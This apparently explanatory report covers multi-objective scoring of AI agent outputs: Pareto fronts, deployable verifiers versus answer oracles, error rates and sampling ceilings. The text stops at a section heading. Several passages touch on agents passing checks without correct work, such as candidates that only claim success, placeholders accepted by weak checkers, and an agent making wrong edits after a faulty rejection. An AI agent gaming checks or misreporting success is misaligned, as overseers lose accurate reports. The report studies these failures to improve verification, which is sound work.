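# Scoring AI agent outputs on several objectives with checkers available at deployment

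## What is scored, by what, and for what use

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write text) connected to software that lets it act. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next command. A run may last seconds or many hours, and it usually ends with an output such as a corrected program, a report, or a booked flight.

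Someone has to check whether an agent's output is good. For code, an engineer can run tests, time the program, scan it for security holes and check how much the agent's work cost. The best output often differs from one measurement to another, and none of these measurements is equivalent to knowing the right answer.

### Candidates, verifiers and oracles

A candidate is one complete output of an agent, such as a patch, a program or a workflow, that is waiting to be scored. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run, which records everything the agent wrote and did, from its outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. For example, an agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Most scores are based on the outcome, though the cost of a run has to come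 from the transcript.

A verifier is any procedure that takes a candidate output and returns a verdict or a number. A deployable verifier, such as a stopwatch or a security scanner, can do this on a new task in real use without the right answer to that task. An answer oracle is a source that contains the right answer or verdict. Examples are an exam's answer key and the hidden tests used to grade agents' submissions on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. Oracles exist only for tasks that someone has already worked through, so a newly reported bug has none. Their main use is therefore to measure, on old tasks, how much a deployable verifier misses.

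A verifier can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a bad candidate that it accepts, and a false negative is a good candidate that it rejects. (Security engineers tend to use "false positive" for a warning about harmless code. If such a warning causes a good patch to be rejected, the rejection is a false negative in the sense used here.) In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that no amount of care can eliminate these errors, because any verifier only approximates what people want from a piece of software, which they cannot fully state in advance.

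Each verifier gives one score, but software usually has more than one objective. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, observes that a program may compile and still fail its tests, or do everything its users asked and still expose a security flaw. A candidate's reward vector is the list of its scores, one for each objective.

### Five patches for a slow search endpoint

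A fictional example illustrates these terms. A company's search endpoint, the part of its website that answers search queries, is slow. An engineer runs an agent on the problem five times. Each run produces a patch (a set of edits to the existing code), and four instruments give the following readings.

| Patch | Tests passed (of 40) | Slow-request latency | Serious scanner findings | Cost of the agent's run |
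|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 180 ms | 0 | $0.90 |
| B | 40 | 90 ms | 1 | $0.60 |
| C | 38 | 60 ms | 0 | $0.40 |
| D | 40 | 200 ms | 0 | $1.10 |
| E | 40 | 120 ms | 0 | $1.40 |

Latency here is the time the patched endpoint takes to answer its slow requests. The scanner is a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns. The first three columns describe the patch, and the last describes the run that produced it.

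Some of the comparison needs no judgment about what matters most. Patch A passes as many tests as D and has as few findings, and it is both faster and cheaper. Nobody who cares only about these four objectives has a reason to prefer D. The relation between A and D is called Pareto dominance, and Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define it formally. Turn every score so that higher is better, which for latency, findings and cost means putting a minus sign in front. Patch A becomes (40, −180, 0, −0.90) and D becomes (40, −200, 0, −1.10). A vector **v** dominates a vector **w** when

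v_i ≥ w_i for every objective i, and v_i > w_i for at least one.

The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates. Here it consists of A, B, C and E, and a quick check confirms it:

- No patch is faster than C, so none can dominate it.
- Only C is faster than B, and C passes fewer tests.
- Only B and C are faster than E. B has a finding and C fails two tests.
- Only B and C are cheaper than A, and the same two objections apply.

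The front depends on which objectives are included. Without cost, E dominates A, because the two then differ only in speed. Cost can arguably be left out when comparing the five patches, since the money has already been spent. It matters more when choosing which agent to run next or which behaviors to train into it.

Dominance rules out D but cannot narrow the other four patches any further. Hayes and colleagues describe this as a partial ordering, in which some pairs have a winner and others, such as A and E, do not. To choose one patch, somebody has to decide how much a millisecond is worth against a dollar or a failed test. A scalarization is a rule that applies such a decision to turn a reward vector into a single number. Formally, it is a function u from ℝ^d to ℝ, where d is the number of objectives. It may be a weighted sum, or it may begin with a gate, a check that a candidate must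 pass before its other scores count.

Scalarization makes the choice possible, but it discards information. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. If asked why it did not swerve, a robot with a single score can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate scores, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then dispute the estimate or the priority given to the dog's safety over the vase. Their guide concerns agents that act over many steps, where the vectors describe whole courses of behaviour, but the same definitions apply to finished patches.

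All of this relies on measurements from the four instruments. An oracle would also show that patch E fails on an input that none of the 40 tests covers, and that the scanner's finding in B is a real flaw. E is therefore a false positive of the test suite, yet it is on the Pareto front and nothing in its row indicates the failure. An engineer who required 40 passed tests and no findings, then chose the fastest remaining patch, would deploy E. B's row does include a warning, but without the oracle nobody could tell whether it was a false alarm.

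Patches like E are fairly common. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave fourteen AI models 26 long engineering tasks. The agents could test their work against some cases, while others stayed hidden until grading. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every check on the visible cases but scored zero on the hidden ones.

### Three uses of a score

How much harm a false positive like E does depends on what happens to its score next.

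The simplest use is to accept or reject a single output. Mercor (2026), a company that recruits experts to write tasks for AI systems, describes verifiers that hold back an agent's work until it clears a threshold and return feedback for another attempt. It also uses the same verifier definitions to grade finished work in production and to compare models and prompts offline. Anthropic lists three ways to combine several graders into one verdict, which are to require all of them to pass, to set a threshold for their weighted score, or to mix the two. If a verifier wrongly accepts or rejects an agent's patch, the result is one bad release or one needless rerun.

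The second use is search, which means choosing among many candidates or improving them round by round. The simplest form, best-of-N, generates N candidates and keeps the one that scores highest. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, measured how well different verifiers make this choice. A language model wrote five solutions to each problem in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and each method picked one of the same five. Always picking the first solution gave a correct answer 72.3% of the time.

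| How the solution was chosen | Correct | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| First of the five | 72.33% | – |
| Tests that a model wrote | 75.03% | +2.70 |
| Public tests supplied with the problem | 80.47% | +8.14 |
| Oracle | 84.07% | +11.74 |

The oracle row is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the same five solutions, because it counts a problem as solved whenever at least one of them is correct. The public tests captured about 69% of the available gain and the model-written tests about 23%. The difference between the two kinds of tests is larger than the difference between using model-written tests and using none.

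On longer work the shortfall looks similar. Cole and colleagues had eight attempts from each model at each task, and picked the attempt with the best score on the visible cases. Over the 21 tasks where they could compute such a score, this raised the result on hidden cases by 6.4 points compared with a random attempt, about half of what an oracle's pick would have gained. For the software tasks alone the share was only a third, and they put this down to false positives. (On a few tasks, aircraft design among them, the agent could not have worked out the visible-case score for itself, so even these figures are a little generous to a verifier in the field.)

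Search also changes what kind of score is useful. A gate rejects patch C because it breaks two tests, but the patch may be the most promising of the five for a search to build on, since it is the fastest and fails only those two tests. In Google Cloud's AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on versions that scored well. *Evaluator implementation patterns*, Google Cloud's guide for AlphaEvolve users, advises giving a program that passes four of five tests a score of 0.8, because a bare "fail" doesn't indicate which changes bring a program closer to passing. It also recommends returning the separate scores along with the total.

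The third use is training, in which the scores change the model itself. The paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has the model produce several outputs for the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's average score as the baseline. It then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like those that scored above the average and less likely to produce outputs like those that scored below it.

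If the five patches were such a group and tests passed were the only score, the average would be 39.6. A, B, D and E would each score 0.4 above it, and C would score 1.6 below. Training would then push the model towards patches like B, which has a security flaw, and E, which has a hidden failure, as strongly as towards patches like A. If a bonus for speed were added, B and E would both score higher than A.

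Verifier errors matter more in training than at a gate. According to the Qwen Team, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalize correct behaviour. A mistake at a gate may let through one bad patch, but the same mistake in training can change what the model writes on tasks the verifier has never checked, and the engineer who finds the problem there may not know where it came from.

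### Tools that return several scores at once

Software for scoring agents has begun to support reward vectors directly, including NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's toolkit for building training environments. Its documentation page *Multi-Reward Verification* describes a small task in which the agent must call a weather tool for a given city. The verifier returns three scores, each 0 or 1. "Correctness" records whether the call names the right tool and city, "schema_valid" whether its arguments are well formed, and "format" whether the agent made exactly one call with no surrounding text.

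The verifier then outputs the same scores in three forms. GRPO and other methods that accept only one number get a single score, here the sum. Training methods that treat each objective separately get a labelled list. The evaluation report gets a separate field for each score, so that a developer can see an average for each objective. The sum alone doesn't show how an output scored on each objective. For example, a total of 2 might mean the right call with extra prose around it, or a cleanly formatted call for the wrong city.

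Harbor is a framework for running agents on tasks, and the *OWE-Bench* tasks use its format. Its *Reward Kit* gets a similar result with folders. A developer sorts the checks into subfolders, and the weighted average of the checks in each subfolder becomes one named score. The output is a short file with, for instance, 0.75 for correctness, 1.0 for structure and 0.6 for quality. A check can be a few lines of code or a question to a language model, such as how readable the program is on a scale of one to five. If the developer leaves all the checks in one folder, the model's readability rating and the test results are averaged into a single number.

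Some of the ready-made checks in Harbor's *Built-in Criteria* give graded scores. One gives full marks to an agent that stays within a set number of turns, then reduces the score linearly to zero at double that number. With a budget of 20 turns, a run of 30 scores 0.5. Others check whether a command finishes without an error, or whether its output equals an expected text.

That last check needs someone to supply the expected text, and NeMo Gym's "correctness" score likewise compares the agent's call with a stored right answer. Its "schema_valid" and "format" scores don't need an expected answer, so they could run on any new request. The output gives each score as a name and a number, without showing which ones can be computed when there is no expected answer.

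## Deciding which checkers will exist at deployment

Before running anything, a developer can work out which scores can be computed without a stored answer by listing every input each checker reads and asking whether it will exist when a new task arrives. The task description and the candidate always will. The inputs that won't are usually small, such as an expected value, a list of which tests count, or a number that the score is divided by. If an input can only come from someone who has already solved the task, the checker relies on an oracle.

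All four checkers in the search-endpoint example will be available at deployment. The tests are in the company's repository, the slow requests are in its server logs, the scanner comes with a list of dangerous patterns, and the model provider sends a bill. It is harder to tell whether some other checkers will be available.

| Checker | What it needs besides the candidate | Available for a new task? |
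|---|---|---|
| A project's regression tests | Test files, and a choice of which should still pass | Files yes, choice only as a guess |
| A benchmark's hidden tests | Tests that developers wrote along with the fix | No |
| Tests written by a model | Task description and current code | Yes |
| Comparison with a reference solution | The solution | No |
| Language-model judge | A prompt, sometimes with reference facts | Depends on the prompt |
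| Labelled set used to design the agent | Answers to old tasks | Not needed once the design is fixed |

### The hard cases

Regression tests, which check that existing features still work, are among the checkers most likely to exist at deployment, but a benchmark may select them using information that won't be available then. For each task, SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects, lists the tests that pass both before and after the developers' own fix. The test files are public, but nobody can compile this list before a fix exists. *Agentless* (2024) describes a simple repair system that works without the list. The system runs every test in the project, keeps those that pass on the unrepaired code, and has a language model remove any that a correct fix might legitimately break. It solved 96 of 300 tasks this way, compared with 98 using the benchmark's list.

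Choosing tests without the list is hard. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) used the list to define which tests are relevant and found that agents struggle to select them. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), a reduced set of old tests helped one agent solve 43 tasks it had missed, but the agent also failed 17 it had solved. Old tests also can't check the new fix. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), trimming 6,724 working patches with only the old tests as a guide would delete 2,540 pieces the patches needed.

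Hidden tests do not qualify as checkers available at deployment, even when an agent seems to be running them. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which the agent's own testing found no failures. In 52% of those runs, the agent had run the file or module that holds the hidden tests, yet 28% of the patches from that group failed the hidden tests. Presumably the agent's copy of the file was older than the tests that came with the fix.

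The public tests that did well in Hu's comparison also aren't available for every task. A programming contest supplies them with each problem, but a new bug report comes with no test that triggers the bug. Agentless therefore generates tests that can be used at deployment, though they may be wrong. It has a model write up to 40 test files from the report, discards those that don't reproduce the bug on the current code, and uses the most common version of the rest.

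A new task has no reference solution, and even when a task has one, matching it can be a poor test of correctness. Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues (2026), in *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, studied questions about cause and effect that have several correct answers. In one audited subset, their checker selected 21 valid answers, 11 of which differed from the benchmark's listed answer. The checker uses a graph of which variables influence which to test an answer against the rules of causal inference. It works on any new question that supplies the graph. If a question doesn't supply it, the true graph isn't available at deployment, so they have the model include a graph in each candidate answer and check the answer against that.

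Whether a language-model judge can run at deployment depends on the inputs it needs. The judge in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, compares an answer with a list of facts the answer should contain. Real requests don't come with such a list, so that judge won't be available. A judge that needs only the request and the state of the files before and after the agent's work can still run, because those inputs exist at deployment.

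Labels can also be used earlier, during development. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested configurations of an agent on tasks with known answers and ranked them by correctness, using token cost to break ties. On a new task, the finished agent uses its record of those runs and gets no labels. The agent can therefore be deployed, but its configurations can't be ranked the same way at deployment because that requires known answers.

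### When the meter is deployable and the score is not

*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) introduces ERP-Bench, a set of 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks. The agent works in Odoo, software that companies use to record orders, stock and invoices, and in most tasks it has to fill customers' orders while spending as little as possible. The verifier calculates the spending from the final records using each supplier's official price, so an agent can't appear to save money by typing in a lower one. A real company could measure spending the same way.

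The score needs more than that. Let *a* be what the agent spent and *e* the lowest spending that satisfies every constraint. For *e* of at least a dollar, the score is

100 if a ≤ e + 0.25, and otherwise 100 · exp(−5(a − e)/e).

An agent's score depends on the optimal spend. An agent that spends $3,300 scores 100 if the optimum is $3,300, 61 if it is $3,000, and 4 if it is $2,000. Rana and Ivanov find the optimum by writing each task as a formal optimization problem and running a solver. They then generate the instructions, the starting database and the verifier from the solved problem. Real requests rarely arrive as formal optimization problems. A company that had formalized one could run the solver itself and have the best purchasing plan before the agent started.

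This part of the score carries 60% of the weight and counts only if the agent satisfies all the constraints. Agents did so in 25.9% of trials and reached the optimum in 17.4%. A company that wrote down its own rules could compute something like the rate of satisfying all constraints, but not the rate of reaching the optimum.

Ranking candidates within one task doesn't require the optimum, *e*. Since *e* is the same for every candidate, ranking by raw spending gives the same order as ranking by score, apart from ties at the top. The optimum matters when someone wants to add the spending score to other scores, average it over many tasks, or know whether even the cheapest candidate is cheap enough. For those purposes, a company would have to substitute a number it has, such as a budget. Similarly, a company can measure a running time of 90 ms at deployment, but it needs the reference solutions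 to rank that time among them.

### Writing a checker before there is anything to check

Many new tasks come with no test of correctness, so someone has to write one. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives this job to a coding agent. On tasks that involve files, code or databases, the agent receives the task description and the starting state, but no reference solution, official tests or labels. Before any candidate output exists, it writes a program that will later pass or fail each one.

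Veritas adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

- **A list of evidence.** It states what the checker will be able to read when it runs, such as the database before and after. If nothing on the list can show whether a candidate met a requirement, the agent must declare that requirement unchecked. Where the database and the candidate's messages disagree, the database decides.
- **A library of 19,603 rules.** These cover obligations in fields such as finance and law that a task description tends to leave out. The agent looks up the few that apply.
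- **Nine principles for writing checkers.** For example, a candidate that only claims success must fail, and a correct one in an unexpected form must pass.

One task was to write a program that locates damage on a plate from ultrasonic signals. The starting files contained a placeholder that always returned the plate's center. An ordinary agent's checker tested only whether the answers were well-formed coordinates, so it accepted the placeholder. The Veritas checker altered the signals to imitate damage at three chosen points and required an answer within 3 cm of each. It needed no oracle because the correct locations were already known.

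Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers' verdicts with the official ones, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A missing verdict counts as an error. All the agents below used the same model, GLM-5.2.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Best of seven ordinary agents | Veritas |
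|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 166 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 435 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 189 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (research computing) | 219 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The leads are small, and two runs of one ordinary agent on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, so the ranking is weak evidence. With another model, GPT-5.6-sol, an ordinary agent beat Veritas on all three benchmarks where they could be compared. Removing the writing principles had a much clearer effect. Agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.787 to 0.250, because the agent wrote more checks and rejected more good candidates. The main weakness of the Veritas checkers is still that they are too strict. On Terminal-Bench they rejected the untouched starting state in 97% of tasks, but accepted the reference solution in only 45%.

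Veritas doesn't fully pass the sorting procedure. On τ²-bench, the task description includes the task author's statement of what the task is meant to test, which a real customer wouldn't provide. Veritas's 77 airline rules come from other tasks in the same benchmark, so an airline would need to supply its own.

### Using the same checker again

A checker written once for a recurring request can fail when the starting data changes. In *AgentProofBench*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) tested reused checkers on tasks in web services such as Linear, an issue tracker. In one task, the agent must assign garden plot B3 to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. That status was "Active" when a model wrote the checkers, and "Dormant" in a later version of the task. One checker had stored the word "Active", so it rejected correct work and accepted a candidate that had wrongly changed the status.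 Another checker by the same model read the starting status each time and made no mistakes. A stored answer is easy to miss in an inventory of inputs because it is inside the checker's code.

The experiment covered 48 tasks. In each task, the instruction stayed the same while a change in the starting data altered the correct result. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, each wrote 96 checkers.

| Checkers with no errors (of 96) | Flash | Pro |
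|---|---|---|
| Original data | 89 | 83 |
| Changed data | 83 | 81 |
| Changed data, plus a replay of an old decision that is now wrong | 82 | 79 |
| Same tests as the row above, checker rewritten for the changed data | 82 | 86 |

Most checkers still worked after the change. Rewriting them did not change the number that worked for Flash and raised it somewhat for Pro, though the differences in average accuracy could be due to chance. After about ten to twelve uses, a stored checker also cost less than asking a model to judge every result afresh.

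The few faulty checkers did a lot of damage once they decided when an agent could stop. Ning and colleagues tested 44 pairings of a checker with an agent's run, starting each from two saved points. Both starts ended in a correct delivery in 32 of the 33 pairings where the checker had made no errors on the changed data, but in only 1 of the 11 where it had made any. In one case, a checker rejected correct work, the agent responded by moving two issues to the wrong team, and the checker then accepted the result.

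Even so, the agents did better with no checker. From the earlier of the two saved points, agents asked only to finish the job and preserve completed work made 42 correct deliveries out of 44, compared with 33 with the stored checkers. A developer should therefore compare a new gate with giving the agent more time.

### Where an oracle belongs

Identifying the faulty checkers in that experiment required outcomes with known verdicts, and therefore an oracle. This is legitimate as long as the oracle isn't used to choose candidates on the tasks that produce the reported result.

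Training and design can use answers to old tasks, as Huang and colleagues did. NVIDIA's weather example is also fine, because the stored call is available in training and the trained model has to work without it.

Developers can also use an oracle to calibrate a deployable checker, which Hu recommends doing before deployment. They first count how often a wrong first answer has a correct alternative among the other candidates, then measure how often the checker finds that alternative and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a perfect choice among five answers would have added only 3 points. Letting a model choose lost 1.7 points, so a developer with these results would leave the selector out.

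The oracle needs checking too. Zhang and colleagues ran the official verifiers of 146 τ²-bench tasks on candidates whose correctness they knew, and only 89 of the verifiers classified every candidate correctly. Rana and Ivanov confirmed that the solver's plan received full marks on all 300 of their tasks and that taking no action received zero.

The remaining use, final evaluation, needs tasks that were not used for design or calibration. Zhang and colleagues tuned Veritas over 32 rounds against official verdicts, partly on the same τ²-bench and SWE-bench tasks in the table above. They added Terminal-Bench and TB-Science after finalizing the three additions, so those two rows are better evidence of how it would do on new tasks.

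### What a report should disclose

A score alone doesn't show whether an oracle helped to select the candidates. SWE-rebench, another benchmark of software tasks, warns of two misleading practices. One is to count a task as solved if any of N attempts succeeds and report this as the success rate of a single attempt. The other is to use information from the final tests. To rule these out, a reader needs to know:

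- **Where each checker's inputs came from.** This includes test lists, thresholds and reference values. *Agentless* is a good model, since it states that the system left out the benchmark's test list and gives the result with the list as well.
- **Which tasks supplied labels** for training, design or calibration, and whether any of them reappear in the final evaluation.
- **How many candidates there were per task, and what rule chose among them.** Results that depend on an oracle belong in separate, labelled rows. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) reports its oracle variants only as diagnostics.
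- **What kept the labels away from the selector.** Vaidya and colleagues froze the candidates, had a program remove every field that gave away the answer, and restored those fields only after the choice was final. In Veritas, the code that writes checkers never imports the code that scores them.

Outsiders can catch some leaks without the developer's help. SWE-bench (2025) compared the patches in its leaderboard submissions with the projects' original fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 6.7% of a submission's patches matched exactly, but in one submission 78.7% did. The comparison can detect copied fixes, but it would miss a system that wrote its own patches and used the hidden tests to choose among them.

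## Checking correctness without the answer

A test runs a candidate on one input and compares the result with an expected output that the test's writer worked out. Passing doesn't show that the candidate is correct on other inputs. For example, one exercise in HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, asks for a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A program that also truncates each number to an integer passes the original tests because they contain only integers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, caught this false positive with HumanEval+, which adds many more tests to the same exercises.

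Developers can catch more of these errors by adding tests or by having an agent investigate the result. Some errors will remain, and even a low error rate can limit a system's accuracy no matter how many candidates it generates.

### Tests written by an attacker

When a task comes with few tests, a model can write more. Inventing inputs is easy. The hard part is knowing what a correct program should output for them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AdverMCTS*, narrow this problem down by looking for inputs on which candidate programs disagree. Their system works on programming-contest problems with at most five public tests each, and repeats four steps:

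1. A solver writes programs. Those that pass the public tests, and any tests the system has already added, enter a pool.
2. An attacker reads the programs in the pool and proposes inputs likely to split them. The system runs the programs and keeps the input that produces the most distinct outputs.
3. An arbiter reads the problem and the competing outputs and picks the correct one, or discards the input as invalid.
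4. The input and the chosen output become a new test, and the solver's search steers away from the reasoning behind programs that fail it.

The same language model plays all three roles. If two programs give different outputs and the problem has one right answer, at least one program is wrong. If every program makes the same mistake, their outputs agree and the attacker finds nothing.

The arbiter also makes mistakes. On TACO, one of the two problem sets, about 80% of the new tests agreed with a reference solution. When the programs voted on the right output instead, only 38% did, because the majority output was often wrong.

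Even with these flawed tests, the system solved 49.7% of problems on APPS, the other set, compared with 43.4% for a similar search that used only the public tests. Giving the attacker two attempts per round instead of one raised the result on the hardest APPS problems from 31% to 36%, but further attempts helped little and sometimes hurt. Li and colleagues suspect that searching harder for disagreement produces more tests that may be invalid.

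### Verifiers that gather evidence

Many agent tasks end in a changed system, such as a configured server, and have no simple input and output to test. Evaluators commonly have a language model read the record of the run and score it. But the record may omit facts that matter, and the score doesn't show what the model checked.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to investigate the finished state instead. One model turns the task description into a list of requirements without seeing the agent's work, so the agent can't redefine the task as whatever it managed to do. Other models propose a check for each requirement, run it, and review whether the result is good evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict on a scale from "verified" to "refuted", and never counts a check that can't run as a pass.

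Sun and colleagues tested this on 445 recorded runs, five for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They rebuilt each run's final state by replaying its commands. A method got credit for a task if its top-ranked runs included one that passed the official tests.

| Method | All 89 tasks | 36 tasks with both passing and failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Model scores the record | 74 | 24 |
| Agent-as-a-Verifier, same model | 80 | 30 |
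| Oracle | 86 | 36 |

On the other 53 tasks the choice made no difference, because either all five runs passed or none did. The lead is less secure than it looks in the table, because the best published result for the scoring method, with a different model, is about 78 tasks. The credit rule also favors a method that leaves several runs tied for first place, but a deployed system would have to submit one of them.

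The six misses had three causes. In two tasks, a failing run passed because the checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In two others, the only good run failed because a model applied one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, some decisive checks couldn't run, in one case because the test environment couldn't run an image-segmentation model.

The official tests also had gaps. A program for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalue passed all of them, but the verifier found an input, with entries around 10²³, on which the program violates the condition stated in the task. A verifier scored against these tests can therefore be marked wrong for correctly rejecting a program.

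Gathering evidence is slow. When Sun and colleagues also attached the verifier to a working agent, so that the agent could correct its mistakes before finishing, runs took about ten times as long. The agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63. Some of that gain may come from extra work alone, since the system sent the agent back up to three times when it tried to stop without a certificate. The right comparison would be an agent given the same time but no verifier, especially since Ning and colleagues' agents did better with more time than with a stored checker.

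### Measuring the error rates

When a developer runs a verifier on candidates that an oracle has already labelled, two rates matter:

- **t**, the share of correct candidates that pass
- **f**, the share of wrong candidates that pass, which is the false positive rate

Li and colleagues did this for their attacker's tests, using programs that had already passed the public tests, with the benchmark's hidden tests as the oracle. They report that the attacker caught 165 of 291 wrong programs. The other counts below are calculated from their percentages.

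| | Attacker's tests reject | Attacker's tests accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs | 165 | 126 | 291 |
| Correct programs | about 44 | about 229 | about 273 |

They report 56.7% recall, a 16.1% false positive rate and 78.95% precision, counting "this program has a bug" as the positive result. The tests caught 56.7% of the wrong programs and rejected 16.1% of the correct ones. This report calls those mistaken rejections false negatives. Of all the programs the tests rejected, 78.95% were wrong.

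For someone deciding which programs to accept, t is therefore 0.84 and f is 0.43. The table shows that 229 of the 355 accepted programs are correct, or about 65%, compared with 48% before the attacker's tests. None of the three published figures gives this percentage.

A small labelled sample can make an unreliable judge look accurate. In *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents*, Asgari, Kiciman and colleagues (2026) had an agent's own model write judges for customer-service and app-control tasks. In each of five settings, they used six labelled tasks to choose a change to the judges and four more to decide whether to keep it. In three settings the judges already agreed with all four labels, so nothing changed. But a judge that is right only 80% of the time would agree with all four labels 41% of the time. In later use, the judges accepted 13% to 53% of failed attempts,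 depending on the setting, and rejected about a quarter of the good ones.

### The accuracy of the first candidate to pass

Suppose a share p of an agent's candidates for some problem are correct. A random candidate is correct and passes with probability pt. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Among the candidates that pass, the correct share is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

This is also the accuracy of a system that generates candidates one at a time and submits the first to pass. With t = 0.95:

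| Correct candidates (p) | Wrong candidates that pass (f) | Accuracy of the first to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.51 |

In the last row, the verifier rejects nine out of ten wrong candidates, but almost half of the candidates it accepts are wrong. Wrong candidates outnumber correct ones nine to one, so the tenth that get accepted are nearly as numerous as the correct ones.

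The formula is easier to use as odds. Among candidates that pass, the ratio of correct to wrong is

p/(1 − p) × t/f.

Cutting f from 0.1 to 0.02 multiplies these odds by five, while raising t from 0.95 to 1 multiplies them by only 1.05. For the attacker's tests in AdverMCTS, t/f is about 1.9, so passing them roughly doubles the odds that a program is correct.

False negatives matter more when the agent has few attempts. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined a language-model judge of bug fixes on SWE-bench Verified. With a single attempt per bug, submitting only patches that the judge rated at 0.5 or higher lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected good patches and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient threshold worked best with two attempts, and a stricter one worked best with four or more.

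A developer can also use the formula to work out how many labels are needed. If 2 of 20 wrong candidates pass, the estimate of f is 0.1, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32. With p = 0.3 and t = 0.95, the accuracy could then be from 56% to 97%. If 20 of 200 pass, the estimate of f is still 0.1, but the accuracy range narrows to roughly 73% to 87%.

### Why more samples do not raise the ceiling

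Let s = pt + (1 − p)f, the chance that any one candidate passes. For candidate number k to be the first to pass, the k − 1 before it must all fail, so it is both first and correct with probability (1 − s)^(k−1) · pt. Adding this up over N candidates gives the chance of submitting a correct one:

(pt/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The second factor is the chance that something passes, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The first factor is the accuracy from the previous section and doesn't contain N. Further sampling makes it likelier that a candidate will pass, but that candidate is as likely to be wrong as before. With p = 0.3, t = 0.95 and f = 0.1:

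| Candidates (N) | Correct one submitted | At least one correct candidate exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 71.3% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 79.3% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 80.3% | nearly 100% |

Stroebl and colleagues introduced this argument in 2024, when many researchers hoped that a weak model could match a strong one by trying again until its answer passed. This can't work if the weak model's answers that pass the tests are correct less often than the strong model's first tries. They used HumanEval's tests as the verifier and HumanEval+ to judge whether the programs that passed were correct, with at least 200 programs per exercise for most models. Several models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single answers, so no amount of sampling would have let those models match it. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests, so the result partly reflects the quality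 of HumanEval's tests.

Iyengar proves that the same ceiling applies to a system that picks at random among all the candidates that pass. If the verifier gives scores and the system submits the highest-scoring candidate, the limit is instead the accuracy of candidates at the very top of the scale, which can be higher or lower. Choosing by one combined score gave correct answers to 86–93% of the mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected candidates. On GPQA's science questions, the same method got 43% right, less than a single call to a judge did.

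### When problems differ in difficulty

The formula applies to a single problem. In a mixed set, easy problems tend to produce a passing candidate early, so the problems left after several rejections are mostly hard. Hard problems have a higher share of wrong candidates, so a candidate that passes late is less likely to be correct than one that passes early.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two kinds of problem, using values fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. Easy problems make up 58% of the set, and 87% of the programs for them are correct. For hard problems, 13% are. Every correct program passes, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones. These values imply the following:

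| Attempt, if all earlier ones failed | Chance that the problem is easy | Accuracy if this attempt passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 58% | 84% |
| Second | 17% | 58% |
| Third | 3% | 42% |

With unlimited attempts, the system would submit a correct program for 72% of problems and a wrong one for the rest. Putting the average p into the formula would have predicted 84%. Using the average always overestimates the ceiling when t and f are constant and t is larger than f, so a developer should calculate the ceiling for each problem and then average.

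If submitting a wrong program does harm, the number of attempts should also be limited. Suppose a wrong submission does as much harm as a correct one does good. In the two-kinds model, a second attempt is still worthwhile, but a third is more likely to add a wrong program than a correct one. Stroebl and colleagues used real samples and set the harm of a wrong submission at four times the benefit of a correct one. The best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated computation as free.

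Verifier error rates can vary with difficulty too. Iyengar found that the judge of bug fixes was more lenient on easy bugs. On GPQA, a forecast from pooled error rates was that nine judge calls per answer would add 10 points over one call, but the actual gain was 4.8 points. The forecast using each question's own error rates was 4.6 points.

### A new model needs new error rates

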